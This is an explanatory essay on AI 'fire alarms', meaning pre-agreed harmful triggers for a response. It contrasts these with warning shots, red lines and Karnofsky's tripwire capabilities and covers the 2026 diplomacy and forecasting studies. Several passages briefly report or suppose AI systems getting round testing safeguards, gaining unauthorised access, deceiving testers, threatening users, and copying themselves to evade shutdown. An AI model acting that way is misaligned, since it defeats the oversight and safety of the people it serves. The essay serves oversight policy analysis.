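# AI "fire alarms": agreeing in advance which harmful events will trigger which response

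## What a fire alarm does, and why AI was said to have none

An AI "fire alarm" is a harmful event that people agree beforehand to treat as the signal for a particular action. The event might be a death, an AI system breaking into a company's network, or a bad result in a laboratory test. The phrase goes back to a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn of disaster from advanced AI. He argued that AI has no fire alarm and never will.

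An alarm in the newer sense has four parts: a trigger, a judge, a response and a deadline. An office fire drill has all of them. The trigger is the observable event that starts the process, such as smoke reaching a certain density at a detector or someone breaking the glass on a call point. The judge is whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred. In a building, that decision is mostly made in advance, because an engineer has already set the detector's threshold and any employee may break the glass without asking a manager. The response is what particular people must then do. Staff walk to the nearest exit and gather in the car park, wardens check the toilets, and somebody calls the fire brigade. The deadline is the time by which they must finish, which for a fire is a few minutes. One purpose of a drill is to find out whether everyone can get out that fast.

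No part can replace another. If there is no deadline, people finish their emails before leaving. If nobody has settled who judges whether there is a fire, people argue in the corridor about whether someone burnt the toast. If nobody in particular is responsible for the response, everyone hears the bell and waits for somebody else to lead the way out, which does happen, as described below.

### The smoke-filled room

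The classic evidence that people need this, even though smoke is itself a fairly good sign of fire, is an experiment that the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a room, then piped in white artificial smoke through a vent in the wall. They wanted to see whether anyone would report it before they stopped the experiment after six minutes, by which time the smoke was thick enough to make people cough.

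Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Others sat in groups of three genuine participants, and somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups. Another ten students each sat with two actors whom the experimenters had told to look at the smoke, shrug and carry on writing, and one of the ten reported it.

The 38% reporting rate for groups of three is worse than it looks, because any one of the three could have reported the smoke. If each member had acted independently with probability 0.75, as students did when alone, the chance of nobody reporting it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, so roughly 98% of groups should have reported it. Being in a group made each person much less likely to act. The samples are small and the participants were students at one university, but the gaps are large. Yudkowsky, who had read a number of replications, described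 the effect as blatant but allowed that any famous psychology result now deserves some doubt.

Psychologists call what happens in that room pluralistic ignorance. Each person privately suspects a danger but takes the others' calm as evidence that there is none. A student sees the smoke, isn't sure what it means, and glances at the other two while hiding his worry. They are hiding theirs too, so they look unworried to him and he goes back to his form, which reassures them in turn. All three end up calmer than they would have been alone, although nobody has shared any information about the smoke.

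There is some disagreement about why people stay calm when those around them do. Yudkowsky thinks they fear the embarrassment of panicking over nothing. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the group AI Impacts, points out that Latané and Darley themselves favoured a slightly different explanation, in which people with calm companions don't interpret the smoke as a possible danger. Participants who stayed did tend to say afterwards that they had thought it probably wasn't smoke. The counts fit both explanations, but an alarm would help in a different way under each. It would give embarrassed students, who already believe there may be a fire, an acceptable reason to leave, whereas it would have to change the minds of students who had convinced themselves the smoke was steam.

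The other idea Yudkowsky takes from this setting is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Three students can each know there is smoke without it being common knowledge, because each may wonder whether the others have noticed it or would call it smoke. A loud bell removes that doubt, because each student knows the others heard it too.

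### Yudkowsky's case against waiting

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued against a view then common among AI researchers, that research on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe could wait because AGI was decades away. AGI is a system able to match people across the whole range of intellectual work. He took these researchers to be waiting for some unspecified future event after which everyone would know that it was time to start, and he argued that no such event was coming.

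Yudkowsky's argument starts with real fire alarms, which are poor evidence of fire. He could not remember a single time he had left a building because of an alarm and there had been a fire. Smoke coming under a door is much better evidence, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when they hear an alarm. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they would do the opposite. So he concludes that they are unsure how other people will react. An alarm lets them leave without looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody has heard it.

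Yudkowsky's next premise is that signs of approaching AGI will never give people this permission, because the signs will always be open to argument. Part of his reason is a selection effect. Nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a little about progress in AI and much more about chess, which a machine could play superbly with methods that were of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had recently beaten the best human players at the board game Go, was a more serious sign because its methods were more general. But he could not prove this to someone who preferred to say that Go had turned out to be easy,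 and people could say the same about any later milestone.

Yudkowsky adds that experts are badly placed to foresee a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one himself. Both men were at the forefront of their fields. Other researchers know less than the leading team, and the date of a breakthrough depends on what that team knows. Researchers also tend to judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard their work feels. Frontier work always feels hard, even though a graduate student with tools from five years later can often repeat it in a week. On Yudkowsky's reading, prominent scientists had in effect said they would be convinced when they could see for themselves how to build AGI or no longer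 found their jobs difficult, by which time it would be too late to prepare.

A couple of historical anecdotes are weak evidence by themselves, since people have also often said "fifty years" and been right. Yudkowsky grants this, but claims that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. His better evidence concerns how little support the confident forecasts of 2017 had. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and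 60%, and within months a paper reported results of up to 70%.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey, led by Grace, of 352 researchers who had presented at two major machine-learning conferences. One group of respondents gave a 50% chance of all occupations being automatable in 121 years. Others, asked the nearly equivalent question of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, said 44 years. Yudkowsky thinks the gap shows that people were giving numbers with no model behind them. The order of the questions explains part of the gap, because the 121-year group had first given dates for a series of particular occupations, and someone who has just given a late date for one job will naturally give a later one for all of them. Even so, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on the framing are too unreliable to plan around.

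The last premise is that waiting would be a mistake even with a reliable date. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien fleet due to arrive in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Anyone who preferred to wait should at least have a schedule of what to do and when to begin. People who said it was too early to work on AI safety had no such schedule, which suggested to him that they were putting it off. He therefore advised people to act on the warning signs already present. He expected most people to remain about as uncertain as they were until very near the end, and those waiting for a shared signal to keep waiting.

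### Grace's objections

Grace replied at length four years later. She agreed with about half of the essay and tentatively accepted that fear of looking frightened discourages caution nearly everywhere. She was undecided on whether AI would get a fire alarm, but she thought the essay's account of how alarms work was wrong even for fires.

People sometimes ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm added, the person alone still gets up to investigate, while the one surrounded by actors stays. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait where they are, several of them increasingly nervous, and some later explain that they assumed someone would fetch them if it mattered. Grace collected about a month of Twitter posts about ignored alarms in an airport, a hospital and a meeting attended by representatives of the town fire marshal. She also recounts the 1979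 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Diners there were reportedly reluctant to leave before they had finished or paid, though Grace says she doesn't know how well supported that explanation is.

Posts about ignored alarms show that a fire alarm doesn't reliably get a paralysed group to act. They are poor evidence of how often it does, because people post about an ignored alarm when they find it remarkable and rarely report that an office emptied as usual.

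Grace's more interesting objection is that if a fire alarm creates common knowledge, it is unclear what that knowledge is. It can't be that there is a fire, since everyone knows that there usually isn't. It could be that there is a small risk of fire, and Grace shows how that might work in principle. Someone who thinks the risk is 5%, but fears her friends will think she is someone who would flee a 0.01% risk, may be less willing to leave than if they all openly shared an estimate of 1%. But hardly anyone has a figure in mind when an alarm goes off. The best candidate she finds is common knowledge that it is now correct to leave, which spares people the awkward step of judging how much risk justifies leaving. However, she finds no clear answer to how everyone could have come to agree on that. She adds that if alarms sometimes fail to move people, and people know this, then no one who hears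 an alarm can be sure that others will see it as a reason to go.

She thinks an alarm mostly gives people evidence they can point to, which doesn't depend on the sense of smell or the anxiety of the person who wants to leave. Similarly, a hypochondriac is easier to believe with a reading from a medical instrument. Such evidence comes in degrees and doesn't require a single dramatic event. There was already plenty of it about AI in 2021, including the language model GPT-3 and surveys in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent.

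Grace gives a different account of how groups get out of danger. Evidence accumulates, discussion gets louder, and a few people call the problem early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next few to do the same. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. If most people once believed the earth was flat and disliked being contrary, a day when its roundness became undeniable to everyone would have helped, but they could have changed their minds without one. Grace therefore recommends that people correct for their own bias towards nonchalance and look for ways to make frank discussion easier, rather than either acting before they are convinced or waiting until they die.

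Much of the disagreement is about timing. Yudkowsky expects the evidence to look about equally murky until shortly before AGI, which would make it hard to persuade people gradually. Grace expects the evidence and the conversation to keep developing. She concedes that this process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge. The smoke experiment doesn't help decide whether it is, because Latané and Darley ended it after six minutes. A more open public conversation wouldn't refute Yudkowsky either, since he allowed that one could happen very late.

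### An alarm made of people

In *Memo*, a draft circulated for comment in November 2026, Grace (2026) proposes speeding up the conversation through a membership group called Firebell. People would join by endorsing a short statement, whose wording was not yet settled, that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. Members would form what she calls a giant human fire alarm, and their task would be to "make noise", chiefly by telling others and recruiting them. They could also raise the subject at Thanksgiving, write to a politician, wear bell-shaped earrings, or ring real bells across a city at eight every evening. They would have a private forum and a shared, evolving list of such ideas to vote on, possibly with leaderboards for recruiters. Grace hopes that tying everything to one simple statement will keep the message from drifting.

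Firebell follows quite closely from Grace's 2021 argument, and it also makes sense as the reverse of the smoke experiment. When Latané and Darley put two calm actors in the room, nine in ten students sat still. Grace wants people who are worried about AI to show it. If pluralistic ignorance is what keeps the public quiet about AI, a visibly worried crowd would counter it directly, without waiting for a disaster.

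It differs from an alarm with four parts, though. No event sets it off, because its members hold that the emergency has already begun. Each member is her own judge, the response is to spread the word, and there is no deadline. Listeners also can't learn anything about a particular evening from a bell that rings every evening at eight, and some of the people in Grace's own collection of ignored alarms had stopped listening because theirs went off so often. The memo also suggests that members could ring bells outside AI laboratories when these "step further into danger", which is closer to a trigger. For that to work as a signal, the members would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a step.

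### From a sign to an agreement

Yudkowsky and Grace were both writing about signals that arise on their own, a milestone or an accident that people would see and understand together. Whether such a signal ever appears depends on events and crowd psychology, and Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism are decent. They apply much less well to an event that people have chosen in advance.

Yudkowsky himself observed that a fire alarm is weak evidence of fire, nearly always false, and that people act on it anyway. So the fact that every sign of danger from AI is arguable can't by itself rule out an alarm, because whether there is really a fire is arguable every time the bell rings. Buildings have something that AI lacked in 2017, a settled understanding, reached in advance and rehearsed since primary school, of what to do when the alarm sounds. This also partly answers Grace's question about how everyone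 could have come to agree that a bell means it is time to leave, since somebody wrote the rule down and then everybody practised it. Without a rule or practice, one would expect people to wait in their seats, as they do in her films. Yudkowsky came close to this point when he complained that those who wanted to wait had no schedule of timed responses, but he used it only to expose procrastination.

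The change of meaning also distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot and a red line. A warning shot is an event that makes a larger danger vivid, whether or not anybody planned a response. A red line is an outright prohibition. People can still argue over which event to choose, because they have to agree on it while it is hypothetical and they can guess whom it will hurt.

A draft law that the AI company Anthropic was promoting in the US Congress in the autumn of 2026 is an example of choosing a trigger and a response before the event. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), which drew on a copy obtained by Politico, the government could issue a "blocking order" against a model when at least 50 people were at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or when the model threatened at least $1bn of damage to property.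 The response is weaker than an evacuation rule, since the bill as reported would allow the government to act but would not oblige it to. Someone would still have to judge whether the trigger had been met, and a company might dispute that judgment because "at risk of imminent" harm is a forecast. But whether fifty people are in danger this week is a much narrower question than whether AI is dangerous. Under that wording, the government could not use this power against a model that endangered forty people and less than $1bn of property, which is the complaint in Novara Media's headline.

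## Warning shots, red lines, tripwires and if-then commitments

If an AI system endangered forty people, the incident would fall short of the threshold in that draft law, but many people would call it a warning shot, and others would say the system had crossed a red line. Writers on AI risk sometimes use such terms interchangeably, although they mean different things. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether each term refers to an event or to an ability of an AI system, whether harm must already have happened, and whether anyone has promised a response in advance.

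### Warning shots and risk awareness moments

The phrase "warning shot" comes from the sea, where a warship deliberately fires ahead of another vessel to make it stop, without hurting anyone. Writers on AI disagree about whether a harmless event can be a warning shot. Some reserve the phrase for disasters in which an AI system has done large-scale harm and people can see that AI was responsible. Others also count near misses, and perhaps laboratory experiments in which a model tries to deceive its testers. Writers also disagree about whether an event counts if nobody responds to it. The broad definition, an event that makes a larger danger vivid, is easier to work with because it lets one ask separately how much harm the event did and whether anybody responded.

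The definition matters because a common argument against acting now is that there will be warning shots first. If near misses count, that is probably true, and there may already have been some. The 22 political leaders who signed a statement about advanced AI in September 2026 pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). But if only large-scale harm counts, waiting for a warning shot means waiting until AI has hurt many people, and assuming that the first disaster will be small enough to recover from.

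A risk awareness moment is the point after which some relevant audience is worried enough about extreme risks from AI to make drastic measures possible. A disaster could cause one, but so could a new book or a gradual build-up of worry like the one Grace describes. The relevant audience depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders to be worried, while a national law needs worried officials and perhaps worried voters.

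Drastic measures may not follow a risk awareness moment. Governments that accept the danger may have too little time left to write workable rules, or they may decide that the benefits of AI are worth the risk. The United States and China might both want to limit the training of powerful models but fail to do so because each expects the other to cheat. The moment may also never come, if AI advances faster than opinion changes. So the term is useful for asking whether a measure has become politically feasible, but a risk awareness moment can't serve as the trigger in a formal agreement.

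### If-then commitments and tripwire capabilities

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, started instead by fixing the response. He set out the idea in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) explained a type of promise that he had helped to develop the year before and had been encouraging companies to adopt. The developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delaying the model's release, or even its further development, if the safeguards aren't ready. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published policies along these lines, so Karnofsky was partly putting into general terms what companies had begun to do.

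He calls capability X a tripwire capability, meaning one dangerous enough that finding it should trigger strong and possibly expensive safeguards. His example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. A developer could deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Theft matters because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, may be able to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

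Karnofsky presents this as a compromise between people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who thinks the capability is imminent can expect important safeguards soon. Someone who thinks it will never appear can make the same promise and expect to do little more than some testing. This avoids much of the difficulty that Yudkowsky described, since people only have to agree on what should follow if testers find a particular thing, not on whether AGI is close. The sceptic still gives something up, though, because Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards come into force when tests suggest the capability is near. A wider buffer means that developers will more often hold back harmless models.

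Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, then proposed criteria for choosing tripwire capabilities. He wanted a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm, and safeguards difficult enough that developers would need to prepare them in advance. The potential damage had to be very large, and as a guide he used a non-trivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100bn, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10bn. The capability also had to be described clearly enough to design a test around, and be one that might appear fairly soon.

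He ended up with six candidates. A model might advise an amateur on chemical or biological weapons, or greatly strengthen a moderately resourced state's programme to develop them. It might similarly strengthen a state's hacking operations, or dramatically speed up the discovery and use of unknown software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

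Fraud isn't on the list. Karnofsky reasons that a model that was very good at fraud might cause some early incidents, but that banks would then invest more in detection, perhaps using the same sort of AI, before the losses became enormous. With a biological weapon, the first incident might itself be the catastrophe, so the signal has to come from a test. Karnofsky doesn't put it this way, but this suggests a rough rule that the trigger can be a harmful event when people can recover from the first few, and should be a capability when they might not.

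He called the list a sketch. When he wrote it, none of the six items had an in-depth public analysis behind it, and he deliberately left out enforcement, transparency and accountability. The list therefore doesn't settle who would judge whether a model had reached a tripwire, which is a serious gap when the developer runs the tests and loses money if the model fails them.

### Red lines and the Global Call

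*Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) defines AI red lines as specific bans on uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched the Call at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. By the summer of 2026 it had more than 300 prominent signatories, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

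The organisers give examples of red lines but endorse no particular list, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle it. Some examples would ban uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or letting it pass itself off as human. Others would bar developers from building AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, or AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it. The organisers call these "behaviours", but several are capabilities, so a company would cross the line by building such a system, even if the system never copied itself and nobody was harmed.

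The Call's signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make the lines operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers proposed a treaty to harmonise the rules, national regulators to license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. By the end of 2026, however, they hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them.

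Governments had not reached the agreement by late November 2026, and there was little sign that they had started negotiating one. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a summit in Barbados that states should develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. His request suggests that no binding agreement was imminent. Two months earlier, the Call's organisers and AI Safety Connect had jointly issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to open negotiations "now" on international thresholds and an authority capable of verifying them.

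Governments took some steps resembling what the Call asked for. In their September statement, the 22 leaders suggested that UN members explore a new institution, which could set standards and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds. But the statement defined no thresholds and wasn't binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories listed. On 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France, six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the signatories had set no shared risk limits, and CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

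The longest-running negotiation over any of the Call's examples, on weapons that select and attack people without human control, went no better. Guterres had wanted countries to start negotiating an agreement in 2026. Instead they agreed on 21 November to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States. One activist said the talks were in their fourteenth year.

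Part of the reason may be that governments fear different things. Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that their perceptions of AI's risks diverge sharply, particularly between richer and poorer countries. Participants at the Barbados summit wanted advanced AI to stay under human control, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that they also wanted shared pools of computing power and more investment in the Global South's own AI capacity. The Call's organisers are more hopeful. They report that the same six areas of risk, including biological weapons, loss of control and children's safety, came up independently at every workshop. That is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines mostly already think red lines are a good idea. Agreeing on an area of risk is also much easier than agreeing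 on a red line within it.

### Four cases

The table sets these terms beside the fire alarm in its newer sense.

| Term | Event or capability? | Must harm have happened? | Is a response attached beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | Event | Writers disagree | No |
| Risk awareness moment | Neither; a change in opinion | No | No |
| Red line | A prohibited use, behaviour or capability | No | Only if the ban carries a stated consequence |
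| Tripwire capability | Capability | No | Yes, if it is part of an if-then commitment |
| If-then commitment | Neither; a promise about one or the other | No | Yes |
| Fire alarm | Event, which can be a test result | Usually, but not always | Yes, with a judge and a deadline |

Suppose testers find that a model can give an amateur real help with making a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed, but the model has a tripwire capability. The discovery is a fire alarm if the developer has already promised a particular response, someone has the job of judging the result, and the public finds out. Under a commitment like Karnofsky's, the developer must put the safeguards in place before it releases the model. If only the company knows about the finding, it may keep its promise, but outsiders can't check, and other developers won't know that the danger now exists.

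It is also hard to judge whether a model gives "real help". Karnofsky imagines an ideal experiment in which determined people with no relevant expertise try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody could run it, because participants would be producing real weapons. Testers can use a harmless substitute that poses similar difficulties, but that is slow and expensive, so in 2024 they mostly gave models questions about biology and chemistry. Scores on such questions can be too low if the testers prompted the model poorly, or too high if it had memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test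 would be left to show it, so he thinks the developer should probably treat it as dangerous.

An accident that an AI system causes and that nobody had planned for is a warning shot rather than a fire alarm, however many people it kills, because no one has promised to respond to it. It may lead to a risk awareness moment, but governments and companies will have to choose a response under pressure from victims, shareholders and voters, and they may do no more than issue a statement. They could also use the accident to write a rule for the next one, which would make a second accident of the same kind a fire alarm.

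A red line can prohibit a use of AI without setting a response to violations. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted in 2021, calls for a ban on using AI for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens on their behaviour. If a member state introduced social scoring, the others could object, but the recommendation isn't a binding treaty and they would have no agreed penalty to impose. The ban would work as a fire alarm if the states had also agreed that named inspectors must visit within thirty days of a credible report.

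A benchmark milestone, such as a model getting the highest score yet on a mathematics test, is not a fire alarm. It involves no harm and no promised response, and people can say the test was easier than they had thought, as they did about chess. Karnofsky's papers do suggest a use for such scores. An easy test is most informative when a model fails it, because a model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to be a good adviser on biological weapons. Passing the test removes that reassurance but doesn't establish danger. A developer could promise that any model scoring above a certain level will face a much harder test before release, which would make the score a trigger, but only for more testing.

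### What gets lost when people mix the terms

The most common confusion is to assume that a red line comes with a response. When governments announce that a use of AI is unacceptable, people reasonably expect that something will happen to whoever does it. If nothing does, the next government or company has evidence that crossing the line has few consequences. The announcement may also do some damage before anyone crosses the line, because campaigners and officials who think the matter is settled have less reason to argue about inspectors and penalties.

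Unlike a red line with no consequence, which lacks a response, the agreements of autumn 2026 lacked a trigger. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that developers who signed the Paris Call promised to set up ways of shutting their systems down, and that the signatories would strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents. These measures are useful, but without shared limits the signatories had not said what would oblige a company to shut a system down. The 22 leaders also left their thresholds undefined.

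People also confuse red lines, which ban something outright, with if-then commitments, which allow it once the safeguards are good enough. The Call's organisers say that companies have begun putting red lines into practice through their safety policies, but most company thresholds are if-then commitments. In Karnofsky's example, a company may sell a model capable of explaining how to make a biological weapon, provided that users can't get that information out of it. Someone who mistook the threshold for a red line would think the company had broken its promise by selling the model, even though it had kept it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to identify risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", a qualification that is easy to miss.

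The two approaches also differ when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the onus on developers to show convincingly that a model will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. An ordinary if-then commitment requires extra safeguards only once tests suggest that a model has the dangerous capability or is close to it. If the tests are inconclusive, a developer following the IDAIS rule has to hold the model back, while one with an ordinary if-then commitment may be free to release it.

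## The argument for naming the event in advance

Someone could accept all of these distinctions and still doubt that naming an event in advance is worthwhile. The alternative is general caution, where developers test their models, regulators keep watch, and everybody responds sensibly to whatever happens. This approach is flexible, and nobody has to guess today what an accident in three years will look like.

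The argument for naming the event in advance has five premises. People lower their standards once an event has happened. They find it easier to promise a costly response before anyone knows who will pay for it. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. Rival companies are more likely to stop together if they have all agreed on the same public signal. Finally, a precise rule is harder to evade than a vague standard.

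### Standards drift once the event has happened

In 2021 a blogger who follows AI forecasting listed thirteen ways an AI fire alarm might, or might not, come about. He used the phrase in its older sense, and counted an event as an alarm only if it would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, the author of a popular book on the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He gave a 20% chance of an alarm to venture capitalists putting billions into brand-new AI companies while large technology firms occasionally bought one for tens of billions, and another 20% to AI companies spending something like $100bn on computing in a single year. He guessed that AI employees and assistants that misbehaved badly, for example by embezzling money or threatening users, had a 30% chance of setting off an alarm and a 30% chance of getting plenty of publicity without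 one. For self-spreading malicious software he gave 10% to an alarm and 60% to major incidents without one, because he expected people to blame whoever had written the software. He did not plan to defend any of these numbers.

Almost three years later, a reader compared the list with events. An AI company with practically no product had raised $1bn, Microsoft had in effect taken over another worth $4bn, and Microsoft and OpenAI had talked about a $100bn data centre, to be paid for over several years. The reader concluded that the venture-capital scenario hadn't quite happened but was pretty close, and that the connection between warning signs and responses looked more or less random. The possible exception was spring 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause, a joint statement on extinction risk and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google drew a lot of attention to AI safety.

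Drift starts when people judge an event "pretty close" to an alarm. A strict reader could say that $4bn isn't tens of billions and so there had been no alarm, while a lenient one could say that the pattern was obviously there. Nobody had promised to act at either figure, so nobody had to settle the question, and meanwhile people got used to the sums.

Much the same happened with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Forecasters had treated this as a landmark for years. But no government or company had said beforehand what it would do when an AI reached it, so the result was in the news for a week or two, and people moved on to harder problems.

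People are sometimes right to change their minds about what an event shows. After Deep Blue, they decided that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought, and they were correct. A government that had promised in 1990 to restrict AI research once a machine beat the world chess champion would have had to act on a mistaken belief. Triggers written today will also rest on beliefs that turn out to be partly wrong. It is probably best to revise triggers on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, with written reasons, and to apply the old version to anything that happens before the revision. People could then learn from an event without changing the trigger that applies to it.

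### Promises are easier before anyone knows who will pay

Suppose five companies consider a rule in January that would require any of them to withdraw its model for ninety days if it finds that the model has broken into an outside computer network. Exactly one company will have such an accident. It will lose 100 from the withdrawal, and each of the other four will gain 30 from safer conditions and calmer customers. A company that thinks it has a one in five chance of having the accident expects to lose 20 and gain 24, so it agrees to the rule. If the companies first discuss the rule in June, after the accident, the company responsible faces a certain loss of 100 and will argue that the break-in was minor.

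This works only while the companies have little idea which of them will be caught. A company that puts its own chance of being caught at 40% expects to lose 40 and gain 18, so it won't sign, even though its signature matters most. That assumption is therefore more convincing for accidents that could happen to any company than for dangerous new capabilities, which the leading company will usually reach first.

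A bigger difficulty is that signing an agreement doesn't ensure that anybody will keep it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, and people who foresee this will ignore the announcement. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. It declares that it won't pay for dams and levees, but once the houses are there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders know that the government will give in, so they build.

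An AI company that promises to pause is in the same position as the government. The promise is easy to make and reassures regulators. By the time the event happens, the company has already spent money on training, customers are waiting, and a pause would send business to its rivals. Investors who expect the company to back out will fund it as if it had promised nothing, which increases the pressure to back out.

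Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that people can easily understand, so that any departure is obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. They suggested that Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after a two-year delay, which would leave almost no room for improvising. Similarly, an AI agreement could delay any amendment that weakens a trigger by a year, so that nobody could use it to avoid the response to an event that has already occurred. Naming the event early makes it easier for companies to promise a response. But a company that writes its own amendment procedure can also rewrite it, so the delay binds only if a law, a contract or an outside body holds the company to it.

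### People who disagree about the risk can agree on a conditional

Karnofsky hoped that people who expect danger soon and people who expect none could sign the same if-then commitment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has produced some evidence on how deep that disagreement goes. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

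For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics and eleven worriers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worriers were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them, and others came through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31.

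The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the median worrier's from 25% to 20%. Even that change came partly from outside events, since three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Such stubbornness isn't limited to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave some version of "it's complicated".

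The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The best one asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a yes was 1%, and the worriers' was 25%. The table gives each side's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 under either answer to this question and five others.

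| What happens by 2030 | Worriers, if yes | Worriers, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, get resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.78% | 1% | 0.1% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 17% | 23.38% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 23.75% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Countries enforce a pause on AI development of at least six months | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
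| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.67% | 1% | 0.02% |
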